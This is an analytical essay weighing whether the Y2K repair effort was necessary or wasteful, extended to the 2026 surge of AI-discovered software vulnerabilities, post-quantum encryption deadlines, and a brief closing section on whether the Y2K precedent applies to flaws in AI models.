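People who call Y2K a false alarm and people who call it a triumph are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether the flaw was real, and others whether the owners of large systems had to repair them before the date arrived. Even if the answer to both is yes, some of the money may have been badly spent, because a necessary programme can go on too long or cover too much.

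The flaw was real, and the main critics of the repair effort agree. John Quiggin, the Australian economist who wrote the fullest sceptical account, thought the usual story was plausible for old mainframe programs. David Quinn, who ran the systems software group at BT and had written some of its billing and order systems, told InfoWorld ten years later, "I know the dates were wrong." Thomas reports that about 10 percent of Visa's card machines could not handle a card that expired after 1999. The dispute is about how much damage unrepaired systems would have done, and whether their owners could have relied on "fix on failure", repairing a system only if it broke.

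### The case for waiting

In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K compliance was wasted. He had published similar doubts in September 1999, before the outcome was known.

He pointed out that organisations have always lived with faulty software. When a computer fails, staff apologise and work around it. Where a failure would be unacceptable, engineers add an independent safeguard, such as level-crossing gates that drop when the power goes off. He also supposed that careless programs had got dates wrong in every leap year since the 1960s, and that people had corrected the errors so easily that the press didn't notice. The smelter shutdown of 1996 is an exception. A leap-year error is also usually one day out and soon over, while a two-digit year error can put dates a century out until someone fixes it.

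Quiggin's main argument was a comparison between countries. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. According to Quiggin, Italy worked only on critical systems, while Eastern Europe and the less developed countries ignored the problem almost entirely. In November 1999 Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments announced plans to evacuate non-essential embassy staff from some countries. But the new year brought no serious computer failures in the countries these governments had worried about.

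He drew a similar comparison from small organisations. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that over 90 percent of doctors' offices and half of small and medium-sized businesses had not yet addressed the problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had been particularly worried about small businesses and health care, and thought significant short-term economic damage was likely. Before the rollover, CBS News reported that President Clinton was still concerned about some small businesses, schools and hospitals. Yet schools and small firms that had not prepared reopened in January with few or no problems.

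The President's Council suggested that small firms had fixed their problems quickly and not reported them. It cited surveys from before the rollover in which over 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, almost none of which the public knew about. Quiggin replied that this was fix on failure, meaning repairing systems only after they break, and that it had evidently worked. His reply is hard to rebut, because the firms the Council described had done this and carried on without their customers noticing.

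He favoured vigorous repair only for "mission-critical" systems, by which he meant the few that have to respond continuously, such as an aeroplane's navigation. He would have waited and watched for problems in the rest.

### What Cambridge University found

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher on Cambridge University's Y2K committee, made a more detailed case for waiting. Three weeks before the rollover, *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) described what more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges had found when they checked their equipment. These institutions included laboratories with particle accelerators, medical departments that treated patients, and colleges that ran much like hotels.

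Most systems were fine. Most of the faulty ones were PCs and instruments that would work again once someone reset the date by hand. Others would show a wrong date that did not matter. A 24-hour heart recorder, for example, would misdate its tape, but doctors normally interpreted it at once and filed only their report. The university had to replace some radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms, but each had a workaround. For example, if an electronic lock failed, someone could fit a metal one in half an hour. Anderson concluded that none of the bugs would have had a serious impact even if the university had ignored them until January 2000.

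On a web page also called *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson later put the whole cost for a university with 7,000 employees at under £200,000, or less than £29 per employee. He had heard that BT and Unilever were each spending at least £100 million. At the university's rate, an organisation would need about 3.5 million employees to spend that much.

The comparison is less damaging to BT than it looks. Anderson's conclusion excluded systems that would have failed without timely patches from their suppliers, including all the affected major equipment, such as the magnetic resonance scanners. Cambridge needed to do little itself because the manufacturers had already patched this equipment. BT had written some of its own billing software, so no supplier would patch it.

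A university can also close temporarily. Anderson had told colleagues in 1998 that if Britain was in chaos in January 2000, they could send the students home and move the term, as Cambridge had done during outbreaks of plague. His own laboratory wrote only 200 to 300 cheques a month and could have written them by hand. His findings are good evidence about small and medium-sized organisations that bought their software, and he applied them to such organisations. He thought the average small business owner who had done nothing was acting quite rationally.

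### What the defenders could point to

Koskinen thought the world had narrowly avoided serious trouble. If nobody had done any more work after early 1998, he told the Office of International Information Programs, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January 2000, and banks would have had great difficulty working out what they owed and were owed. He also cited Los Angeles County, which went through thousands of systems and estimated that about 60 percent of its "intelligent systems" would have stopped, leaving it unable to pay its staff or people on benefits.

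This estimate is about 150 times Kraft's fault rate for factory controllers. Both could be right, since most of Kraft's controllers did not use dates, while payroll and benefit programs use them all the time. But Koskinen was repeating the county's claim, and he did not say what counted as a system, how long it would have stopped or how hard it would have been to restart. A PC that needs its date reset has stopped in some sense, and Cambridge had many of those. The estimate is better evidence that the flaw was widespread in administrative software than that the county would have broken down.

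Thomas lists faults that people found in time. The Ministry of Defence discovered that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired back at an attacker, because of a fault in the equipment that activates it. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have made ships lose their steering. BP Exploration told its consultants that one error on its oil platforms justified its whole Y2K programme. The consultants worked for Thomas, and he took the Coast Guard case from a website, so neither case is strong evidence. The missile case, which the ministry admitted, shows where fix on failure does not work. A missile system is idle most of the time, so its operators might not have noticed the fault until an air raid.

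The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged that the effort was justified and the spending necessary. Testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the risks of doing nothing were too great. This is a reasonable defence of the decision to act, but it does not show that the testimony was right, and the committee was surprised by how little went wrong abroad.

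### Why a quiet night proves so little

Both sides claimed the quiet rollover as support. This was possible because successful repairs and a small threat would both have led to one.

Suppose that before the rollover someone thinks a large threat and a small threat equally likely. In a country that has made good repairs, the chance of a quiet night might be 90 percent if the threat is large and 95 percent if it is small. A quiet night there raises the probability that the threat was small only from 50 to 51 percent. In a country that has repaired nothing, the chance of a quiet night might be 20 percent if the threat is large and still 95 percent if it is small, so a quiet night raises the probability of a small threat from 50 to 83 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why Quiggin was right to look at the places that had done least. His argument depends on those places really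 having left their systems unrepaired.

Setting an unrepaired system's clock forward is another way to separate the two explanations, since it shows directly what the system would have done. Judging the threat as a whole would require such tests on a fair sample of systems, with a record of how serious each failure was and how long it took to fix. An organisation could also have kept a copy of its old program and run it beside the repaired one in January 2000. In *An echo of Y2K*, Quiggin (blogging as John Q, 2009) complained that nobody had made a serious scientific study of the problem and that the big decisions had rested on anecdotes and consultants' reports. Australia's national effort cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the official account of it ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits.

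Experience in 1999 offered some evidence before the main date. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, before they had finished their repairs, and no critical system was reported to have failed. Quiggin combined this with a Gartner estimate that 35 percent of failures would occur in 1999, which left about twice as many for 2000. He reasoned that since there had been no critical failures in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

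This was a fair reason to expect less trouble, but an estimate of zero is too confident. If critical failures occur independently and three are expected in a year, there is a 5 percent chance of seeing none. By Gartner's proportions, three expected failures in 1999 would mean five or six in 2000. The systems that would fail first were also the ones owners had most reason to repair first, so 1999 was quiet partly because of the repairs. Also, a new financial year tests accounting programs, but not what a machine does when its own clock reaches 00.

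### The Spending Index

Critics pointed to countries that had spent little and done well. The International Y2K Cooperation Center replied with a Y2K Spending Index for 50 countries, meant to adjust each country's spending for its number of automated systems. The index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria.

Nobody had counted the systems, so the Center used telephones instead. It took IDC's estimates of what each country spent in 1999 and divided them by the number of telephone lines in 1997. Thomas quotes the Center's figures for three countries:

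| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines in 1997 | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

The United States spent 340 times as much as Venezuela in total, but only about five times as much per line. Italy spent half as much per line as the United States, which makes it hard to believe that it did almost nothing. If IDC's estimate is even roughly right, Italy, Quiggin's best example of an unprepared country, spent $2.5 billion in a single year.

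But the number of telephone lines is a poor stand-in for the number of computer systems. A pensioner's telephone counts as much as a bank's, and the total doesn't show how many old COBOL programs a country runs. The Center argued that rich countries' systems were also more interconnected and therefore harder to repair, and it measured this by telephones per person too. Sweden had 679 for every 1,000 people and India had 19. Richer countries have more telephones and more money to spend on everything, so a link between telephones and Y2K spending does not show that the spending was necessary.

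The index also doesn't adjust for wages. If a Swedish programmer earned 20 times as much as a Bulgarian one, Bulgaria's $2 would buy as much labour as $40 in Sweden, and the gap would shrink from 159-fold to about 8-fold.

Counting only 1999 has the opposite effect, because it makes the countries that started late look better by comparison. IDC put American spending from 1995 to 2001 at $114 billion, or about $660 per line. If Italy did nearly all its work in 1999, the real gap between the two countries was closer to seven to one than two to one. The index also measures only spending. To show whether the money was needed, we would have to compare it with the number of failures in each country, and the Center's own count of failures was badly incomplete.

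Sweden's place at the top also counts against Quiggin's view that only English-speaking countries mounted a large official response. He attributed their response partly to the news they share and partly to courts that make it easy to sue someone for knowingly ignoring a risk. The Senate committee noted that, according to some analysts, Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States. Fear of lawsuits may have raised American spending, but it can't explain the pattern across countries.

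### Why did the low spenders do so well?

The defenders offered several explanations, including that other countries depended less on computers. Koskinen told the Office of International Information Programs that many power and telephone systems abroad had manual or analogue controls, with gauges instead of digital displays. This is convincing for much of the developing world, but Quiggin called it absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread. He added that if the usual account was right, countries with more old mainframes should have suffered most. That is a good point about offices, though a power station with mechanical gauges has no date to get wrong. The Senate committee's admission that little had been known about automation abroad also weakens the explanation, because the people who cited low dependence in 2000 had not been able to predict its effect in 1999.

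Late starters also had cheaper tools and other people's test results, so they could do the same work for far less money. The Senate committee thought it had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Quiggin objected that this explanation did not fit the earlier claim that people had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He asked why, if the explanation was true, Australia hadn't copied Italy.

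Australia perhaps should have waited, at least with its less important systems, but waiting was a good strategy for a country only if enough others started early. Koskinen said that if everyone had waited until early 1999, the big banks would never have finished, and late starters would have had no pool of tools and test results to draw on.

The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that suppliers' software patches went out worldwide, so people who prepared also protected those who did not. Cambridge's scanners fit this explanation well. A small firm that routinely replaced its PC or upgraded its accounting package might also have removed the fault without thinking about it. But owners still had to install the patches, and the American shops that charged customers repeatedly in January 2000 had not done so. The explanation covers packaged products but not software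 that a company or government department had written for itself.

The Senate committee also thought it had underestimated the influence of multinational companies, which repaired the systems in their factories and offices abroad and pressed the countries around them to prepare, but it gave no figures. Such influence is plausible for a bank's foreign branches or a port that exports oil, but less so for an Italian town hall.

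Finally, the committee said that many countries had simply turned back their clocks, switched to manual operation or put extra staff on duty for the night. These places had prepared, so their quiet night is not evidence about what happens when people do nothing. But turning back a clock is very cheap, and having staff ready to deal with whatever breaks is close to what Quiggin was recommending. The committee's explanation rescues the claim that the threat was real at the cost of conceding that, for many systems, something much less expensive than a full repair was enough. (Some of the turned-back clocks will need attention again, so part of the saving was only a postponement.)

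### Could a large system have waited?

Fix on failure works if the owner can do without the system for as long as the repair takes. Koskinen accepted that many people had made late, improvised repairs and come through well, but said this was impossible for organisations with millions of lines of code. The federal government began its coordinated work in 1995, and its programmers were still working on it in mid-1999.

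Union Pacific estimated that converting its COBOL programs would take 200,000 hours. If the railway had waited until the programs failed and then put 1,000 programmers on the job, each would have had 200 hours of work, or five weeks. This assumes that the work divides perfectly, which it never does, and that the railway could hire that many programmers in January 2000, when every other company that had waited would be looking for them too. It might have got its most important programs running sooner, but it would have been working in a hurry, with little time for tests. Ordinary bugs rarely cause such a rush because they appear at different times.

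Quiggin expected Y2K failures to be spread out as well, since programs handle future and past dates at different times. His argument has some merit, but his exception for critical systems covered only those that run continuously, and many of the largest programs at risk ran at intervals. If a monthly payroll program fails on payday, its owner can perhaps pay everyone the same as last month and has a few weeks to repair it. That might be enough time for a small company with one program, but not for Los Angeles County if 60 percent of its systems had stopped at once.

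Anderson had reason to doubt that companies go out of business when their computers stop working, a claim computer suppliers had long made to sell backup systems. In the early 1990s, the Bishopsgate bomb in London wiped out the systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks could not reach their data for days, but no firm was reported to have gone out of business. After a later bomb in Docklands, companies bought new machines and recovered within a few days. The comparison is only partly reassuring, though. A company can recover from a bomb by loading its old software onto new machines, but this would not fix a date failure, because the flaw is in the software and its backup copies.

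Anderson still worried about banks for this reason. In 1986 he had worked at one that was installing a new accounting package with two-digit years. His manager warned that 180-day deposits would start to fail 180 days before 2000, followed by 90-day deposits and finally current accounts. The bank's leaders refused to change course, and the manager resigned. The problem later cost the bank a fortune, because it had modified the package so heavily that it had to remove most of its changes before it could install the supplier's corrected version. In December 1999 Anderson thought it possible that a large company, perhaps a bank, would collapse. He noted that regulators usually rescue a failing bank by having a stronger one take it over, which would be much harder if the failing bank's computers did not work.

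There is strong evidence that large, purpose-built financial systems needed repair in advance, but it consists mostly of reasoning about how long repairs take, because no large bank left its systems unrepaired. The two most careful sceptics came closer to accepting the need for these repairs than for any other part of the effort.

### The last dollar

At a House hearing in January 2000, Stephen Horn asked whether the money had been well spent and answered, "Of course it was," according to Government Executive's *House bids adieu to the Y2K problem* (2000). He argued that public companies could not afford to squander hundreds of millions of dollars and that their boards would not have allowed it. Computerworld's *Congress fed Y2K spending justified* noted that the committee did not know whether some of the money had been wasted and probably would not investigate.

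Boards can overspend on repairs if nobody is blamed for it. Suppose a repair costs $1 million, and without it there is a 2 percent chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $200,000, so the company should wait. But a manager who waits may have to explain a $10 million failure that everyone had been warned about, while one who pays for the repair can say afterwards that it worked. Quiggin thought that this imbalance in blame, together with the fear of lawsuits, explained the spending better than lobbying by consultants did. Koskinen came close to confirming this when he said that, after a major failure, nobody would have accepted the answer, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right."

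There are signs of the same thing among individual departments and companies. Some Cambridge departments said they needed to replace PC models that others planned to keep and reset by hand, and one asked for a new microwave oven for its staff room. In 1998 Anderson noticed that his local water company was spending about £30 million on Y2K, while a similar company in the north of England was spending about 1 percent of that. He found it hard to believe that their systems were so different. At least one of the boards had probably misjudged the problem, though the figures don't show which.

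Other defences of the total spending are weak. Koskinen said he knew of no bank, power company or telephone company that thought it could have done as well with half the money. These companies were relieved that their systems worked, but they had not tried spending half. Harris Miller, whose association represented companies that sold the repairs, told the same House hearing that the choice was to fix the software or suffer the consequences (Miller 2000, *Information Industry Assesses Y2K Remediation*). Cambridge had done something in between by finding out which faults mattered and leaving many of the others unfixed. Even Thomas, who rejects the idea that Y2K was a myth, says that people exaggerated the threat, some to sell things and others because they thought they had to in order to get anyone's attention.

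The sceptics therefore have the stronger case on small firms, office PCs and simple equipment. Many owners could have waited for something to fail, as long as their suppliers had acted in advance. The main exception is a program that keeps running and gives believable wrong answers, because owners can't fix a failure on the day it occurs if they don't notice it. Nobody noticed the one in Sheffield until May.

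It is also fairer to judge the spending by what people knew at the time. In July 1998 Anderson gave his colleagues rough odds of 5 percent for serious national disruption in Britain, 15 percent for something smaller but still significant, and 60 percent for trouble caused by business failures overseas. He put the chance of no measurable damage to the economy at only 20 percent. Someone who held those views had good reason to pay for precautions, including some that turned out to be unnecessary. Anderson became much less worried after the university's results came in early in 1999.

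Quiggin says that the case for a cheaper strategy was available early in 1999 and decisive by the middle of the year. By then most of the money had been spent. By IDC's figures, American organisations had already spent about $80 billion of their $114 billion total by the start of 1999. If they had all stopped then, they would have saved about $34 billion. Stopping in the middle of the year would have saved about $20 billion, or less if they had kept repairing their critical systems, as Quiggin advised.

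## What did a known flaw and a fixed date make possible?

Quiggin's advice to wait and watch was practical only because everyone knew what might fail and when. That knowledge gave the people repairing Y2K faults several advantages that other large repair campaigns have had only in part.

### The separate advantages

Programmers knew what to look for. The two-digit year was the same mistake in a great many programs, so a software company could write a tool to find it and sell the tool to thousands of customers. This is largely why the price of correcting a line of code fell to a few cents. Knowing the flaw also let owners rule systems out. Kraft could set aside 749 of its 832 controllers once it found that they did not use dates. Someone looking for every kind of mistake can never rule out a system so easily.

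Programmers also knew what would trigger the Y2K failures, so they could test a system by setting its clock forward. With other defects, a programmer can find the flaw by reading code and still not know what would set it off.

Because the date was fixed, managers knew how much time they had left. Regulators counted back from it to set their own deadlines, such as 30 June 1999 for banks to finish their critical tests. A finance director could postpone the work from one budget to the next, but not beyond 1999. The International Y2K Cooperation Center thought the "unyielding deadline" had given the work clarity and urgency. The date also let organisations limit their most expensive precautions to a few weeks. These included all-night watches and bans on system changes, which nobody could have kept up all year.

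Nobody was trying to trigger the flaw, whereas an attacker would have looked for the systems that owners had overlooked. Owners could therefore leave unimportant systems until last and publish what they found. For example, the chemical industry's list of the equipment most likely to fail helped other plants without endangering any of them.

As OMB had pointed out, the Year 2000 work also had an end, unlike work on computer security. GAO noted that a presidential directive in May 1998 aimed to make the country able to protect its critical infrastructure within five years. No particular failure was due in May 2003, and governments are still working on the problem more than 20 years later.

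### What the date did not do

Most organisations did not start early, even though anyone could work out when the trouble would come. Half of the main federal agencies were still assessing their systems in August 1997.

A fixed date can even make waiting seem sensible. A manager who thinks the repairs will take two years may see no reason to start before the end of 1997, since the tools will be cheaper by then. But if the work takes three years, it has to start by the end of 1996. The manager can find out how long it will take only by making an inventory, which is part of the work being postponed.

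Some system owners had still not acted after the rollover. GAO reported that by mid-February 2000, the contractors that process Medicare claims had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, from 872 senders. Officials traced most of these claims to health care providers that had not upgraded their systems.

A widely known date also has a drawback, because people who fear it all prepare at the same time. The International Y2K Cooperation Center had worried that people would empty their bank accounts and hoard medicines. There was no general panic, but at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day, and American sales of food and medicines were well above normal at the end of the year. According to the Center, the coordinators spent most of their effort in the last months of 1999 on maintaining public confidence.

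### Four cases

Y2K is one of four possible cases, depending on whether owners know the flaw and whether they know when it will cause a failure.

| | Date known | Date unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaw known** | Y2K. Owners can search for the flaw, rehearse the failure and plan back from the date. | Encryption that a future quantum computer could break, or a published security flaw. Owners can search and repair, but do not know how long they have. |
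| **Flaw unknown** | A planned change to a large system. Owners can have staff ready and keep the old version, but do not know what will break. | A defect that nobody has found, with a trigger that nobody has foreseen. Owners can look for defects in general and try to limit the damage. |

People can learn about a flaw in their own system from a failure in another. Once the smelter computers at Tiwai Point had stopped, the staff at Bell Bay could in principle have known that their own computers had the same flaw and when it would strike.

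Security researchers also discover flaws, but those flaws have no fixed date on which they will strike. In 2026 AI began discovering flaws on a very large scale.

### The flood of software vulnerabilities in 2026

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to get into a computer system or damage it, and a patch is the supplier's fix. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Since then AI systems have found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). The number of vulnerabilities made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch vulnerabilities that Mythos had found.

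Microsoft fixed 1,413 vulnerabilities in October, more than in any earlier full year, and another 1,093 in November. These figures come from *The patch tsunami is here, and it's not someone else's problem* (Selden, 2026), an opinion article in Newsweek. Microsoft combines most of its fixes into monthly updates, so customers do not install 1,413 separate patches, but an update that changes more of the software gives them more to test.

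Some of the flaws were in code that many organisations share. In October researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs most websites, and in November another AI-discovered flaw affected Java, which about 90 percent of the largest American companies use. As with the packaged programs of the 1990s, one correction could fix the flaw for every owner who installed it.

Unlike the Y2K effort, this campaign has opponents. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it on systems that haven't installed the patch yet. Selden cites the security company Rapid7, which found that in the third quarter of 2026 attackers began using serious flaws an average of three days after publication. During Y2K, federal agencies were supposed to allow more than a year for testing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that a patch now has to go into use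 the moment it is available, which is "going to create instability" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Here's a theory for why everything is breaking down*).

Attackers use very few of the flaws. By Google's figures, which Selden also cites, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July, while attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month from January to August. That is about two to four in every thousand, close to the share of Kraft's controllers that had a date fault. Security teams also find it hard to tell in advance which flaws matter. But nothing Kraft did could affect which three of its controllers were faulty, whereas attackers can choose a flaw because owners have left it unrepaired.

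Selden advises owners of exposed systems to cut off outside access first and then patch at a normal pace. Like switching a smelter to manual control, this gives the owner more time and doesn't require a full diagnosis. It works only if the owner can manage without the connection, so a bank couldn't do it with its website.

It is also unclear whether the work will end. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs in early November that the flood of patches had peaked, according to a headline that Hendrix and Faler list. Joe Levy, the head of the security company Sophos, told Lee that the total for 2027 would be higher still. Levy sells security products, but his forecast is worth taking seriously because AI is also helping people write new software faster, and some of that software will have vulnerabilities of its own, adding to the old ones AI is finding. In the late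 1990s, by contrast, the stock of faulty code was shrinking because programmers had little excuse for writing new two-digit years.

### Did hurried patches cause the November outages?

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, computer failures hit a series of large American organisations. Many people blamed the rush to install patches. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, a blog post by a writer on software failures, collected what each organisation or its customers had reported:

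| Date | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Maintenance, rerouted traffic and heavy use together set off a hidden defect |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A flood of network traffic, possibly from a newly installed router |
| 13 November | Workday, a payroll software company | Services at its backup site wrote to live databases |
| 13 November | Anthropic | None |
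| 16 November | United Airlines | None |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own hardware systems |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A patch for PHP vulnerabilities |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | None |

Only one of the nine failures, the NSA's, has an explicit link to security patches. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reported three days of trouble on the agency's classified network. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after the PHP patches, while the NSA itself mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance".

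Microsoft's failure kept people in more than 70 countries from their email for almost 24 hours. In its report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) blamed a Windows defect found only in the configuration its email service used. The defect caused the failure when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft said that this combination would normally have been harmless. A Y2K tester needed only a date, but someone rehearsing this failure would have had to guess all three conditions.

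An earlier repair may have contributed to the failure. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026), Microsoft's preliminary review listed a software fix as one of the factors, but the company had started installing it more than three months before the failure, so it was not a patch rushed out in November.

The aviation failure led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. Scribner (2026), in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*, reported that the network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which may have overwhelmed old equipment. Investigators suspected a new router in Arkansas. Officials said the work there was to replace old copper wire with fibre-optic cable, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), so it was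 modernisation rather than a security patch. The FAA then disabled the suspect function on about 60 similar routers, which it could do because it had identified a likely cause and knew where else it had installed the same equipment.

The evidence for a wider link to patching comes mostly from officials and executives. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that Wall Street executives and NSA sources told Congress that security updates were triggering the outages. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, also blamed real-time security patching for recent banking glitches. Moynihan was well placed to know about his own bank, but he had reason to prefer an explanation that showed banks being careful. JPMorgan Chase, whose failure delayed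 payments at other banks, mentioned only a bug.

Mark Giles, research director at the company that runs the outage tracker Downdetector, thought the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence". He told Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, that Downdetector normally records slightly more than one large American outage a week, and that this week had four. If these outages are independent and average 1.1 a week, chance will produce a week with four or more about once every nine months. Downdetector also flagged 67 services on 17 November, compared with a usual 16. That is harder to attribute to chance, but one failure can bring complaints about many services that depend on it, and Downdetector counts complaints but does not identify their causes.

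At least five of the nine failures (at Microsoft, the aviation agency, Workday, the NSA and Apple) seem to have followed a deliberate change or test. This is fairly good evidence that working on large systems can break them, as some Y2K repairs did. There is much weaker evidence that hurried security patches caused all nine failures. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything".

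### Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Most secure communication relies partly on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates using the physics of very small particles, could solve the main ones. Owners of affected systems know about the flaw, but nobody knows when someone will build such a machine. The remedy is to replace the vulnerable methods with new ones, called post-quantum cryptography.

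The US government has set its own dates. On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed an order with two deadlines for the most important federal systems (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*). By 31 December 2030, agencies must replace the methods two computers use to agree on a secret key. By 31 December 2031, they must replace digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The previous target was 2035 (Kim, 2026, *Trump Quantum Orders Set 2031 Deadline, Cite 'Harvest Now' Threat*).

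The keys probably come first because an attacker can start exploiting that weakness before a suitable quantum computer exists. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a summary of the order, notes that foreign actors may already be collecting encrypted data to read later. If someone intercepts a diplomatic message in 2026 that must stay secret for 25 years, and the first such computer appears in 2040, the message becomes readable 11 years too early. Replacing the encryption in 2030 would not prevent this. Signatures can wait a little longer because an attacker cannot forge one until the computer exists.

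This resembles the look-ahead failures of Y2K, except that a car loan company in 1995 could see its program fail, while the owner of an intercepted message sees no sign of a problem.

So far the government has mostly taken preparatory steps. Each agency had 30 days to name someone to lead the work (dig.watch, *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*). Two days after the order, OMB told agencies to replace their encryption in phases and submit plans (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). In October NIST, the federal standards body, published a roadmap for adopting post-quantum encryption (Dille, 2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*). A pilot project is due to finish by the end of 2027 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic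 Attacks*).

Unlike OMB's quarterly reports on Y2K, none of these steps measures how many systems agencies have converted. But the agencies have more time. The order came four and a half years before its first deadline, while Clinton created his Council less than two years before the rollover.

As in the 1990s, owners can search their systems for a known weakness and test whether the new encryption works with their other equipment. But they cannot rehearse the attack itself, because nobody has a quantum computer powerful enough to carry it out.

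### Can an imposed deadline replace a natural one?

An imposed deadline can help when a problem has no fixed date. In an invented example, a bank thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone will break its encryption, which would cost it $100 million. Replacing the encryption costs $20 million. Waiting a year saves about $1 million in interest but adds an expected loss of $5 million, so the bank should act now. A manager with a one-year budget may instead compare the $20 million with the $5 million and wait. The figures are the same the next year, so the manager waits again. After ten years, there is a 40 percent chance that the attack has happened. A deadline ends the delay if the manager takes it seriously.

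That belief is harder to hold when a government can change the date. The order brought the American target forward by four to five years, and a later president could move it back. A manager who expects a postponement has a reason to delay that nobody had in 1999. But a government can also bring a deadline forward if the danger looks closer, or stagger the deadlines for different work so that owners do not all need the same experts at once. Y2K planners could move or stagger only their intermediate deadlines.

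Those intermediate deadlines were also imposed, and they had mixed results. Federal agencies missed OMB's March 1999 deadline, but by the end of that month bank supervisors, who could punish delay, had rated nearly all FDIC-insured banks satisfactory. Penalties probably made a difference, but the banks also knew that their systems would fail in January 2000 if they did nothing, so their record does not show that penalties would have been enough without that date.

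The encryption order does put some commercial pressure on suppliers. According to Kim, a change to the government's purchasing rules will extend the 2030 requirement to federal contractors. Companies that want to keep selling to the government will have to meet it, much as suppliers in the 1990s had to produce certificates to keep their customers.

Whoever finds a software vulnerability often sets the deadline for fixing it, by giving the supplier a fixed time before publishing the details. Lee reports that Anthropic recently shortened this period. Such a deadline is partly natural, because attackers can do more harm once the details are public, but a shorter one leaves less time to test the patch. Supervisors can also press owners to install patches faster. Pape (2026) reports in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* that the European Central Bank was doing so in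 May 2026, while American regulators had set no formal expectations for banks.

Agencies can also meet an imposed deadline by narrowing what it covers. *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, explains that the encryption deadlines apply to systems whose failure could be severe or catastrophic and to "high-value assets", which exclude national security systems and which agencies have some freedom to designate. An agency that is behind could be tempted to designate fewer. The federal list of critical systems also shrank in 1999, possibly for good reasons.

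The two kinds of deadline differ most in how easily people notice a missed repair afterward. A payroll program that nobody had repaired would soon produce visible errors after 1 January 2000. On 1 January 2031, a computer that still uses the old way of agreeing on keys will work exactly as it did the day before, so its owner may believe that the job is finished, and only an inspection will show otherwise. Even if an attacker later breaks the encryption, the owner may not notice, because the attacker has every reason to keep it secret.

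## How far does the precedent apply to flaws shared by copies of an AI model?

A flaw in an AI model usually belongs to the hardest of the four cases, in which owners know neither the defect nor what will trigger it. People have compared AI with Y2K anyway and drawn nearly opposite lessons from it.

### What people take from the comparison

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, an online forum post by a specialist in software maintenance, treats Y2K as a disaster that people prevented. (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.) The post takes its examples from Thomas's lecture, and its author hopes that dealing with dangerous AI will go more like Y2K than like COVID. It suggests that Y2K went better than the pandemic because computer specialists did most of the work, no new variant of the bug undid it, and the work had an end date. People could also change the date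 on a computer to see what would happen if they did nothing. A reader replied that companies could treat Y2K as a single investment made at some point over three years, while COVID precautions had to start within weeks and continue indefinitely.

These are good reasons, but they weaken the case for Y2K as a model for AI. No test of an AI model is as simple as changing a date, and developers keep releasing new models that can have new flaws, so the work has no obvious end. The post uses its list to compare Y2K with COVID but does not apply it to AI.

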